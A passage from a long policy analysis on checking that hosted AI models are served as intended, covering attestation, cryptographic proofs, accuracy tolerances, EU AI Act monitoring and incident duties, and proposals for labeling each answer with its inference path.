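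An exact match, however, shows only that the host ran the software in its records, and that software may be faulty. A program that imitates every step of a TPU and its compiler would also imitate the compiler fault of August 2025, drop the same tokens and report a perfect match. To expose the fault, the checker has to use a different implementation that it has good reason to trust. Anthropic's faulty code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so comparing the TPU results with those might have exposed the fault. But different implementations round differently, so the checker needs a tolerance again.

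Cryptographic proofs have the same limitation and require much more computation. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the weights. In 2024, one system took 986 seconds to produce a proof for each step of a 13-billion-parameter model. Ong and colleagues calculated that a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days at that rate. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the most efficient full system takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to read the prompt. Such systems also prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers or fixed-point arithmetic. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the live model can choose a different one from that version, and then even an honest company can't produce a proof. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a compromise that requires less computation, in which the company proves only how far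 its answers to a random sample of requests are from the claimed model's.

### What a signed report from the chip shows

Hardware attestation checks the software before it runs. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the machine calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes, and signs it with a key that traces to the chip's manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version. If the approved package includes a hash of the weights, the comparison covers them too.

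On current NVIDIA and Intel hardware, the GPU releases the keys for a session only after these checks succeed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of this protection at less than 7% for a small Llama model and almost nothing for a 70-billion-parameter one. However, according to the same survey, these systems are not designed to stop an attacker with physical access to the machine.

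Attestation could have caught some of the faults described earlier. A customer who knew which version of vLLM to expect from Microsoft's Azure could have spotted the outdated one before sending any test questions. Attestation would also be a good way to find servers that had missed an update.

Attestation would not have caught Anthropic's compiler bug, because Anthropic had deployed the software and weights it meant to deploy, so every signature would have been valid. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) makes the general point that attestation certifies what is installed and "offers no guarantee over what the device subsequently computes". The available protocols also depend on particular GPUs and don't extend to TPUs or Trainium, which were two of the three kinds of chip that served Claude in 2025.

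### Agreeing on an acceptable loss

A company can also require each path to be almost as accurate as a reference, rather than to produce identical numbers. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, a set of benchmarks on which hardware companies compete for speed, has had such a requirement for years. Without it, a company could win by quantising a model so heavily that its answers became useless. For Llama 3.1 405B, MLCommons requires entries in the main division to reach 99% of the accuracy of a 16-bit reference. If the reference scored 80%, an entry would need at least 79.2%.

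For gpt-oss-120b, which it added in March 2026, MLCommons (2026) set three fixed targets:

| Test | Runs of each question | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 8 | 82.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5 | 74.95% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 3 | 84.68% |

The speed test uses easier tasks at low reasoning effort, so a company could have used one setup for accuracy and a faster, worse one for speed. MLCommons added two checks to prevent this. One runs the science questions with the system in its speed-test mode. The other requires the average answer length in the speed test to be within 10% of the reference's, which should catch a system that saves time by stopping early.

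A serving company could apply the same rule to every new chip type or kernel. Unlike exact equality, the rule would allow harmless rounding and work across hardware from different manufacturers. But a path that fails badly on 0.8% of requests can still reach 99% of the reference score, which is the kind of weakness that supporters of proof wanted to avoid.

### How far equivalence reaches

Batch invariance makes answers repeatable on one type of chip with one version of the software, and Thinking Machines Lab doesn't promise more than that. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that batch-invariant kernels don't keep answers the same when a company splits a model across four GPUs instead of two, and companies routinely adjust the number of GPUs for speed. A service that uses TPUs, Trainium and NVIDIA GPUs can therefore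 expect exact equality within groups of similar servers, but will need recomputation or an accuracy tolerance to compare the groups.

Much also depends on where the check begins. If the checker starts with the tokens that the host gave the model, it will accept a prompt that a broken chat template has already damaged. It has to build the prompt itself from the customer's original request. The table applies this to some of the earlier faults:

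| Fault | Recomputation on a trusted implementation | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dropped tokens | Detectable if the check covers sampling | Missed |
| Azure's old version of vLLM | Detectable if the checker builds the prompt | Detectable if the customer knows the right version |
| Kimi K2's missing marker on vLLM | Detectable if the checker builds the prompt | Missed |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | Missed | Missed |

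All these methods would have missed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026. The problems lay in what Claude Code sent to the model, so every server could have returned identical, provably correct results while users complained. Finding such faults requires testing the product as customers use it and judging whether the answers are good.

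## The case for a legal duty to monitor after launch

Testing a product as customers use it takes staff and computing power, and a company can cut back whenever it needs them elsewhere. Anthropic promised continuous evaluations in 2025 but remained free to decide how often to run them. Supporters of a legal duty want companies to keep monitoring even when it is inconvenient, and they want a regulator to be able to ask for the results.

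The case for a legal duty to monitor is most persuasive when it concerns people who aren't customers. A programmer who gets bad code can complain, look up a ranking of hosts and switch. A job applicant rejected by a faulty screening tool usually doesn't know which model read the application, let alone which chip it ran on. The employer could switch tools but may never notice the fault, because it doesn't learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

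*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports similar concerns from three workshops held in 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. One participant said customers had to want monitoring, because otherwise they had no reason to pay for it. Another said companies lacked requirements or incentives to worry about harm to people.

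A regulator could also demand evidence that outsiders can't get, such as the company's own figures for each server pool. A monitoring duty makes a company look for faults it doesn't yet know about, unlike the duties to document or publish that some US states have adopted.

### What Article 72 requires

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI according to risk, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after launch. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider under the Act as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

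The Act's high-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and border control. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product those laws cover. General chatbots and coding assistants normally belong to neither group, so Article 72 would probably not have covered Claude Code or Codex. The article also does not bind a hosting provider that only runs a model for the company selling the high-risk system.

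Article 72 of the AI Act, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Performance means the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The data can come from deployers, the organisations that use the system, or from other sources. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider must include a monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

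The data must also allow the company to judge whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, with consistent performance in both throughout the system's life (Article 15), and logging that helps with monitoring (Article 12). If a new kernel pushed a system's accuracy below the level its maker had declared, the system might no longer comply, even though its weights and original test results were unchanged.

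The Act's definition of post-market monitoring also suggests that companies should review their systems often, because the purpose is to identify any need to "immediately apply" corrective or preventive action. A company that reviewed its system once a year would struggle to do that, but the Act does not set a minimum frequency.

### When a quality fault becomes a serious incident

Article 73 covers what happens after something has gone badly wrong. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out, AI Act providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

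- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A fault in the serving stack could easily count as a malfunction. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the Commission's draft guidance lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples. To be a serious incident, the malfunction must also lead to one of the listed harms. Thai characters in an English answer or a week of mediocre code would not qualify. A compiler bug that caused a medical system to miss urgent cases could qualify if a patient then suffered serious harm.

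The boundary is unclear. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many terms in the definition vague or undefined, which industry has widely criticised. The Commission consulted on its draft guidance until 7 November 2025, and Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. No final version appears to be public.

For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act limits notification to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. Device makers report injuries under the medical-device laws instead.

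The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* lists early detection of risks as one aim of Article 73. Incident reports can serve that aim only partly, because the duty to report begins after harm. If a company discovers that its system gives wrong drug doses when run on one type of chip, and diverts traffic from those chips before anyone takes a wrong dose, it has no serious incident to report. A company also can't report a malfunction it hasn't noticed, so without a duty to monitor, the reporting duty would favour companies that looked less carefully.

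### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act shortly before most of the Act was due to apply. Originally, the Commission had to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, with a list of what each plan must contain, by 2 February 2026. The amendment replaced this with guidance, including a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The lawmakers wanted companies to have the flexibility to set up monitoring "tailored to their organisation".

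The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III, including hiring, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for products under Annex I start on 2 August 2028. If the Commission publishes its guidance on the last permitted day, a company selling a hiring tool will have the guidance for three months before its duties start.

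The postponement covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. The monitoring duty is in Article 72, which belongs to Chapter IX, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date remained 2 August 2026. The duty therefore already applies formally.

The Commission addressed a gap of this kind in December 2025, when the amendment was still a proposal. In slides for national officials, included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), it explained that the postponed sections include Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, no system is high-risk, so duties in other chapters may formally apply without anyone being subject to them. The Commission's example was Article 86, on the right to an explanation of certain decisions, but the same reasoning fits Article 72.

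Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, however, lists Articles 72 and 73 as in force since 2 August 2026 for some of the products under Annex I. This may only reflect the formal start date. The Commission's reading is more convincing, because under Article 72 companies must monitor compliance with requirements that have been postponed. But the Commission's slides are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final word.

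If a company places a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The same rule covers later units of the same type and model, as long as one unit was sold before that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The amendment does not specify whether moving to a new chip type or serving program is a significant change of design. A company could plausibly argue that it isn't, because the weights and the purpose stay the same. If regulators accepted that argument, a hiring tool launched in November 2027 could change chips or serving programs several times without coming under Article 72, even though such changes are a common source of faults.

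### Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. Developers can use the *Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they follow these rules. The code comes from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance.

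Measure 3.5 of the code covers monitoring after launch, but only for models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. The monitoring is meant to show whether those risks may have become unacceptable and whether the developer needs to update the safety report it gave the AI Office. The risks every signatory must consider are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and harmful manipulation, but the measure does not cover faults such as bad flight searches.

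The measure gives examples of methods, which signatories must take into account but need not all use:

- feedback from users, anonymous reporting channels and incident forms
- rewards for people who report faults
- evaluations by the wider community and public leaderboards
- regular talks with people whom the model affects
- watching public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use the model
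- research with universities, regulators and independent experts
- analysis of inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy

A developer that builds its own products on the model must also monitor the model inside those products. This could help find faults like those in Claude Code, but the developer would be looking for systemic risks, not forgetfulness or poor code.

Signatories also promise to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to their models. These evaluators should be able to test the most capable versions on the market, read the models' reasoning where it is available, and test the versions with the fewest safety measures. The code makes an exception for models that qualify as similarly safe to or safer than one whose risks a developer has already assessed.

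An evaluator with access to a model version may not be able to test every path that serves it. For example, the evaluator might use a special endpoint that always runs on the same server pool. If a faulty chat template on another pool dropped the model's safety instructions, customers served by that pool might get help with a cyberattack that the evaluator had seen the model refuse. Finding that fault would serve the purpose of Measure 3.5, but the measure does not explicitly require the developer to compare pools.

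The code also commits developers to reporting serious incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a developer must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and the other listed harms within 15. As with Article 73, a fault that only makes answers worse would not trigger a report.

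### What the Commission and the AI Office can do

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, which Massa, Grech and Scicluna describe as one of the most notable changes on that date. It can evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or to investigate systemic risks. To do so, it can request access to the model through an API or other technical means. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet their obligations, according to FPF.

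The 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office sole authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. This would normally include a chatbot sold by the developer of its model. National regulators remain responsible for some sensitive systems, including those for critical infrastructure and the courts. The AI Office also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

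The office's powers could help it investigate a serving fault. The European Union has authorised the office to demand access to a system and explanations of how it works, inspect business premises, copy records and appoint independent experts. The office can also order a company to keep relevant data, which might include a record of the path that produced each answer. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines and daily penalties.

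A company under investigation can also offer commitments, such as running continuous evaluations on every chip type, and the AI Office can make them binding. But the office can open an investigation only if it reasonably suspects a breach of the Act, and the Act does not require an ordinary coding assistant to write good code.

The office is unlikely to test many paths itself. In its December 2025 slides, the Commission estimated that the proposed supervision of AI systems would require 53 more full-time staff, 15 of whom could come from other posts. With a staff of that size supervising systems from many companies, the office will have to rely heavily on the companies' own records.

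### Which rules require a test of each path

None of these texts explicitly requires separate tests for each chip type, region or hosting provider. Each leaves some room for such tests:

| Rule | Whom it covers | How it could lead to tests of separate paths |
|---|---|---|
| Article 72 | AI Act providers of high-risk systems | An average that hides a failing path may not show whether the system still complies |
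| Article 73 | AI Act providers of high-risk systems | A company may have to compare paths to find the cause of an incident |
| Measure 3.5 | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | A fault on one path could weaken the model's safeguards |
| The Commission's power to evaluate models | Developers of general-purpose models | Officials could ask for access to more than one path |
| The AI Office's powers over systems | Companies that build systems on their own models | A company could offer such tests as a binding commitment |

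Article 72 of the EU AI Act is the strongest legal basis for a duty to test continuously after launch, because it requires data good enough to judge compliance over the system's whole life. Its proportionality requirement weakens the case for such a duty, particularly for a small company that can't see how its supplier serves the model.

### A hiring tool on two types of chip

Suppose a small software company launches a tool in 2028 that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. It buys access to another company's model, which runs on two types of chip. Chip A handles 90% of the applications and chip B the other 10%. The tool normally wrongly rejects 5% of suitable applicants, and the software company's instructions to employers state a limit of 7%.

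One month, a configuration error on chip B cuts off the end of long applications:

| Chip type | Suitable applicants | Turned down by mistake | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,800 | 90 | 5% |
| B | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Both | 2,000 | 120 | 6% |

The overall rate is within the limit, but the rate on chip B is more than twice the limit. Because of the fault, 20 suitable people did not get an interview.

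Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider of a high-risk system, so it has to monitor it. The employers are deployers. The model's developer has obligations for general-purpose models but none under Article 72. A national regulator supervises the tool, but the AI Office would if the model's developer had built and sold it.

The regulator could argue that the company failed to monitor properly, because figures that combine the two chip types can't show whether the tool performs consistently. The company could reply that it didn't know about chip B and that proportionate monitoring doesn't extend to a supplier's hardware. This reply would be reasonable for the first such fault but much weaker if the developer had told customers that it used two chip types.

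The company could detect the problem without knowing anything about the chips. Every day, it could send the tool a few hundred invented applications, including some long ones, for which it already knew the correct recommendation. If the tool gave the wrong recommendation for the same long application about one time in ten, the company would have good reason to ask the developer whether some requests took a different path.

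The developer would probably have to help. Article 25 of the Act requires companies that supply components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. A buyer could use the agreement to obtain a label on each answer showing which inference path produced it, or a way to send test requests to each chip type.

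Whether the company must report the fault under Article 73 depends on which applicants it affected. A large drop in accuracy is a malfunction, but 20 missed interviews are not, by themselves, one of the listed harms. However, older applicants tend to have longer work histories. If the fault mostly affected them, it might breach EU rules against age discrimination at work, which protect a fundamental right, and the company would then have to report it. The company would need to know who was affected before it could decide whether to report.

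### The case against a detailed mandate

A law could remove the uncertainty about Article 72 by requiring, for example, 1,000 test prompts a day on every path. Rao and colleagues provide much of the case against passing such a law yet. They reviewed 87 papers and comments from the workshops, which had more than 250 participants in total. This evidence is largely expert opinion and doesn't show how common each problem is, but several apply directly to inference paths.

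Participants said monitoring lacks trusted standards and it is often unclear what to measure. A legislator would therefore have to choose the prompts, the number of repetitions and the pass mark without an accepted method. Checking whether a system gives consistent service across its infrastructure is the kind of monitoring closest to testing inference paths, and it was among the least discussed in both the workshops and the papers.

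A company needs a baseline to know that performance has fallen, and participants asked how to establish one and how large a deviation should trigger action. The company also often lacks reliable correct answers to compare with the system's output. These answers may arrive late or be expensive to obtain, and some never become available, such as how a rejected job applicant would have performed. Testing with invented applications avoids this problem, but they may not resemble the real applications that a fault affects.

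In a service spread across many machines, each part may keep separate logs, which engineers can find hard to combine. When the model developer, a cloud company and the maker of a hiring tool each hold some of the logs, they may each be unable to trace a job application from start to finish. Combining the logs can also threaten privacy, because times and details of activity can help identify a person.

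Testing also requires paying for computing power and qualified staff. If the hypothetical company with 360 paths ran 1,000 prompts a day on each, it would produce 360,000 test answers a day, many of them from the same servers. A large developer might absorb the cost, but a small company would have less money left for tests suited to its own product.

A detailed rule could also become outdated quickly. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient a year later. A rule drafted after ChatGPT gave nonsensical answers in February 2024 might have required companies to check for gibberish. Anthropic could have passed that check in August 2025 while its router sent short requests to the wrong pool. A check for misrouting would have missed the deleted reasoning in Claude Code the following spring.

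Workshop participants also raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to meet it. If the law fixed the test prompts, hosts would have a reason to tune their systems for those prompts, just as they do for public rankings.

### Setting the outcome and leaving the method open

Supporters of a duty can accept most of these objections, because a duty does not have to prescribe a test. Article 72 requires the company to have enough data to judge whether its system still complies, but lets the company choose how to collect that data. The company can replace a poor test with a better one without waiting for a new law. It can also test a busy path or a sensitive use more heavily, which a rule fixing the number of prompts would not allow.

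Weak demand is also partly why monitoring methods are immature. If a company has to explain to a regulator how it knows that its system still works, it has a reason to set a baseline and organise its logs. Only the company and its suppliers have the records needed to do this.

Medical device regulation shows how such a duty can work. According to *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations under MDR/IVDR* (Al-Faruque, 2026), EU guidance of December 2025 requires manufacturers to collect data continuously from the first sale until the end of the last device's intended lifetime. Each manufacturer writes a plan that states what it will monitor, how often and by what methods. It chooses the methods but must base them on the device's risks and document its reasons. An AI company can write a similar plan. But a medical device usually leaves the factory in a fixed form, whereas an AI company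 can change the chips and software behind a product every week, so its plan has to keep up with those changes.

An open duty is weak because it lets a company choose a method that rarely finds anything. A plan that only counted complaints would have missed the fault on chip B, because applicants don't know they have anything to complain about. Such a plan might still look adequate on paper. One workshop participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures".

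The Commission could use the guidance due in September 2027 to reduce this weakness. In its template, it could ask companies to list the inference paths they know about, state which ones they test separately, and explain why they don't test the rest separately. Companies would not have to run any particular test or number of prompts. The maker of the hiring tool would have had to ask its supplier how many chip types served the model, and would have learned about chip B before the fault occurred. Companies will be free to ignore the template, but a regulator that suspects a problem could still ask for the same list.

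## The case for disclosing how a model is served

Supporters of disclosure want companies that serve models to give a list of their inference paths to customers as well as regulators, so that customers can test the paths they use. A list held only by a regulator wouldn't help the maker of the hiring tool when the tool began to fail.

Customers already have much of what they need for such tests. The travel company from the earlier example can read its own conversations and tell when its booking assistant has searched for the wrong city, but it can't see which path produced the mistake. The company serving the model can see the path, but it may not know that the answer was wrong, and privacy rules may stop its engineers from reading it. Labeling each answer with its path would connect the mistake to the path and use almost no computing power.

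### What a disclosure would contain

A full disclosure would cover eight items:

| Item | Example | How a customer could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The cloud company that ran the model | Compare hosts, or switch |
| Region | Western Europe | See whether failures come from one place |
| Chip type | TPU | Spot a fault like Anthropic's corrupted output, which came only from TPU servers |
| Precision | 8 bits | Repeat its own tests when the host moves to fewer bits |
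| Software version | The release of vLLM in use | Notice an outdated version, as on Azure in 2025 |
| Default settings | Temperature 0.8, repetition penalty 1.1 | Replace a default that harms its product |
| Last test result | 98% of the reference score on 3 December | Compare the score with its own results |
| Known faults | Some tool calls malformed since 1 December | Stop looking for the bug in its own code |

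The first five items can change from one request to the next, so a customer couldn't learn from a web page which combination produced a particular answer. The host would have to attach them to the answer, either in full or as a short path label. It could publish the other three on a web page.

The label should come from the server that ran the model, because a label recording where each request was supposed to go would have hidden Anthropic's misrouting in 2025.

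### One bad path or a general decline

Suppose the booking assistant makes 10,000 flight searches a week and about 2% of them normally fail. One week, 290 fail, or 2.9%. The travel company has logged a path label with every answer, and the labels show three paths. Two very different problems could produce the same total:

| Path | Searches | Failures if one path is bad | Failures if all paths are worse |
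|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 6,000 | 120 (2%) | 174 (2.9%) |
| P2 | 3,000 | 60 (2%) | 87 (2.9%) |
| P3 | 1,000 | 110 (11%) | 29 (2.9%) |
| All | 10,000 | 290 (2.9%) | 290 (2.9%) |

If only P3 is bad, the company can send the host some of the failed searches and ask it to keep the assistant's requests off that path. If all three paths are worse, the company should first check what they share, such as a new version of the model or its own latest change to the prompt. Without labels, it would see 290 failures in both cases and might spend days searching its own software for a bug.

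Chance is very unlikely to explain 110 failures on P3, where the company would normally expect about 20, give or take four or five. But harder requests might. If the router sends long conversations to P3, that path could have more failures even if nothing is wrong with it. The company should compare conversations of similar length, or ask the host to run the same test searches on all three paths.

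The label "P3" is enough for this analysis, even if the customer never learns which chip it stands for. But whenever the host changes the path, it has to change the label too, for example from P3.14 to P3.15. Otherwise the customer can't tell whether Friday's P3 is the same path as Monday's.

### What companies already disclose

Many companies offer version-pinned endpoints, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, whose names include a date or version number. The name doesn't identify the chips, precision or software used to serve the model, but customers tend to assume that the endpoint's behavior won't change.

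Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might reasonably expect stability. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details. Without the companies' confirmation, the researchers couldn't tell whether a change came from new weights, new software or new hardware.

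OpenAI has offered something closer to a path label. In November 2023, it added a field called system_fingerprint to the responses from its Chat Completions API. The field contains a code for the configuration that ran the model, so a developer who sees a new code knows to repeat the tests, but can't tell from the code what changed. OpenAI left the field out of its newer Responses API, launched in March 2025, so customers who moved to that API no longer get the code.

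The precision labels on router sites are more useful for deciding what to test than what to buy. OpenRouter lists the precision that hosts report and lets customers filter by it, though some endpoints are listed as "unknown". A customer who avoided every 4-bit host would have missed DeepInfra's 4-bit copy of DeepSeek 3.1, which did well in Clark's comparison.

Status pages and postmortems can be much more detailed, but they arrive late. Anthropic's status page did not list the 2025 misrouting until five weeks after it began. By then, customers could search their logs for bad answers from August, but no label showed which of them had come from the wrong pool.

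### What the EU requires developers to document

*Article 53* of the AI Act (European Commission) requires developers of general-purpose models to keep two sets of documents about each model up to date. The AI Office and national regulators can request one set. The other is for companies that build the model into their own AI systems, and it must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

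Neither set of documents has to state which chips serve the model, at what precision or in which region. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* requires the documents for companies building on the model to give the maximum size of inputs and, where applicable, the versions of relevant software. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* requires the documents for the authorities to describe the infrastructure needed to integrate the model. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also describe, where applicable, how its software components fit together. A regulator might be able to interpret that requirement broadly enough to cover the serving stack, but customers wouldn't see the information disclosed.

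By contrast, the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires makers of high-risk systems to document the versions of relevant software and firmware. The maker of the hiring tool will therefore have to record versions for its own system, but the model's developer has no clear duty to tell that maker which serving software ran the model.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice must record everything in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Several entries come close to describing an inference path:

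| Entry | Who receives it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Required hardware | Companies building on the model | The developer enters "N/A" if it offers the model through an API |
| Maximum input size | The AI Office and companies building on the model | Which server pools have a smaller limit |
| Distribution channels | Authorities and companies building on the model | The chips and settings behind each channel |
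| Address of the endpoint | Authorities, on request | Which path answers a request to that address |
| Hardware for measuring inference computation | Authorities, on request | Whether the live service uses the same hardware |

The hardware entry is blank for customers who use an API, although they are the ones who can't see the hardware for themselves.

The most promising rule is Measure 1.2 of the AI Office's code, which lets companies building on a model ask for more than the form contains. If a company needs the information to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the AI Act, the developer must answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The maker of the hiring tool could ask which chip types had served its requests and whether their precision had changed. It would have a good argument for needing this information, because its tool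 must perform consistently. But it would have to think to ask, and the developer could still invoke trade secrets.

Measures 7.1 and 7.6 concern the safety report that developers of models with systemic risk give to the AI Office. The report must describe the model versions on the market and how they differ in risks and safeguards. The code's examples of versions include models fine-tuned for different purposes or connected to different tools, but not copies running on different chips. A developer must update the report when it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. A quantised copy could qualify as a version the developer must describe if it had weaker safeguards, but not if it were only worse at a task such as booking flights.

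These rules are weakest for open-weight models. Article 53 exempts developers of free and open-source models from both sets of documents unless the model has systemic risk. A host that only runs somebody else's model under its original name would not normally be the provider under the AI Act, so it would have no such duty either. The Commission can amend both annexes to keep up with technology, and could use that power to add an entry on how developers serve their models.

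### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It covers frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must include the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require any developer to disclose the chips, numerical precision or region used to serve a model.

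Each large developer sets its own criteria for what counts as a substantial modification in its published safety framework. Even if a developer counted a move to 4-bit numbers as substantial, the law would only require a new report with the same entries, none of which covers numerical precision.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by that date, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Lawmakers amended the act in March 2026 to match California's law more closely, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the two states' transparency reports as identical. New York also requires large developers to file a "disclosure statement", but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lists only the company's names, offices, owners and contacts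 as its contents.

Both states define a frontier developer by who trained the model, so a company that only hosts other companies' models has no duty to report. New York's new oversight office can consider additional publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps ask large developers to list their inference paths, but it would have to connect the request to the law's main purpose of preventing catastrophes.

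### Trade secrets and security

Hosts of the same open-weight model compete largely on how efficiently they serve it. A rival that knew a host's chips, precision and software could estimate its costs and copy its methods. This is a reasonable objection to publishing all eight items, but a weak one to publishing a label like P3.14, from which a rival would learn almost nothing.

A host could explain its labels to large customers under a confidentiality agreement and file the full details with a regulator. California already takes a similar approach by letting frontier developers redact trade secrets from their published documents. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. States could also share confidential filings. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*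 (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulation to share AI safety reports securely. But confidential filing doesn't help customers test anything, so it can only supplement the labels.

Disclosure can also help attackers. Someone who knows that a path runs an old version of a serving program can look up that version's security holes. If the host announced that one path had lost its safety instructions, people would know where to send dangerous requests. The host should fix such a fault, or take the path out of service, before publishing the details.

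The locations of the weights are sensitive too. To protect against theft, the AI Office's code asks developers of the most capable closed models to keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores the weights, or to take an equivalent measure. A company with such a registry could list its chips and regions with fairly little work. But the registry would also be useful to a thief, so companies should tell customers the general region and chip type, not the datacentre addresses.

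### How many notices customers would get

Nebius told Chauvin and colleagues that it makes changes regularly. If every host announced every change, customers would soon stop reading the notices. At the hypothetical company with 360 paths, a compiler update for one chip type would produce 120 notices.

Chauvin and colleagues nevertheless believe that companies should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, because such changes could make research harder to reproduce. A host could satisfy both sides by changing the path label after every change but sending a notice only when the change is material. It could define a material change as lower precision, a smaller context window, a new default setting, or a drop of more than one percentage point in its scores on its published tests. Researchers could monitor the labels, while most customers would rely on the notices.

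Customers might receive a manageable number of notices. The 37 suspected changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year, so a customer using five such endpoints would get about four notices a year. The researchers counted only large, abrupt shifts, and a lower threshold would produce more notices. Even with their strict threshold, they flagged one change, on an endpoint run by Chutes, that was probably a superficial edit to how the software converts tokens into text.

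A threshold based on test scores works only if the host's tests are good. Anthropic's evaluations did not show the problems users reported in August 2025, so the company would have had no falling score to announce. Path labels could still have helped, because customers could have noticed that their bad answers often came from the same pool.

### Labels that nobody verifies

A host could serve a model at 4-bit precision and label it 16-bit. California and New York forbid frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They also forbid large frontier developers from making materially false statements about how they follow their own safety frameworks. A false precision label would usually fall outside both rules. A contract or ordinary consumer law might cover it, but the customer would first need evidence, which is difficult to gather from outside.

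Still, a false label is a specific claim that a customer can challenge. A host that discloses nothing about precision can switch to 4 bits without contradicting anything it has told customers. Unverified labels would also help with honest mistakes, such as Azure's outdated software and Anthropic's misrouting, because a company that doesn't know about a fault has no reason to falsify the label. They would be much less useful against a host that secretly quantises a model to save money, because that host has a reason to lie.

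## Whether routine tests can find real faults at a bearable cost

A customer can use a truthful label to identify which path produced a bad answer, but someone still has to notice that answers have become worse. Supporters of continuous testing expect routine tests to detect the decline before customers complain. Sceptics can point out that Anthropic already ran regular evaluations in August 2025, but they were too noisy to reveal three faults. Much of this disagreement is about how many prompts a test needs, which depends enormously on where the company sends them.

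### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a healthy service passes a fraction p of its test prompts, and a fault lowers the overall pass rate by δ. The company wants to know how many prompts, n, it must send to detect the drop.

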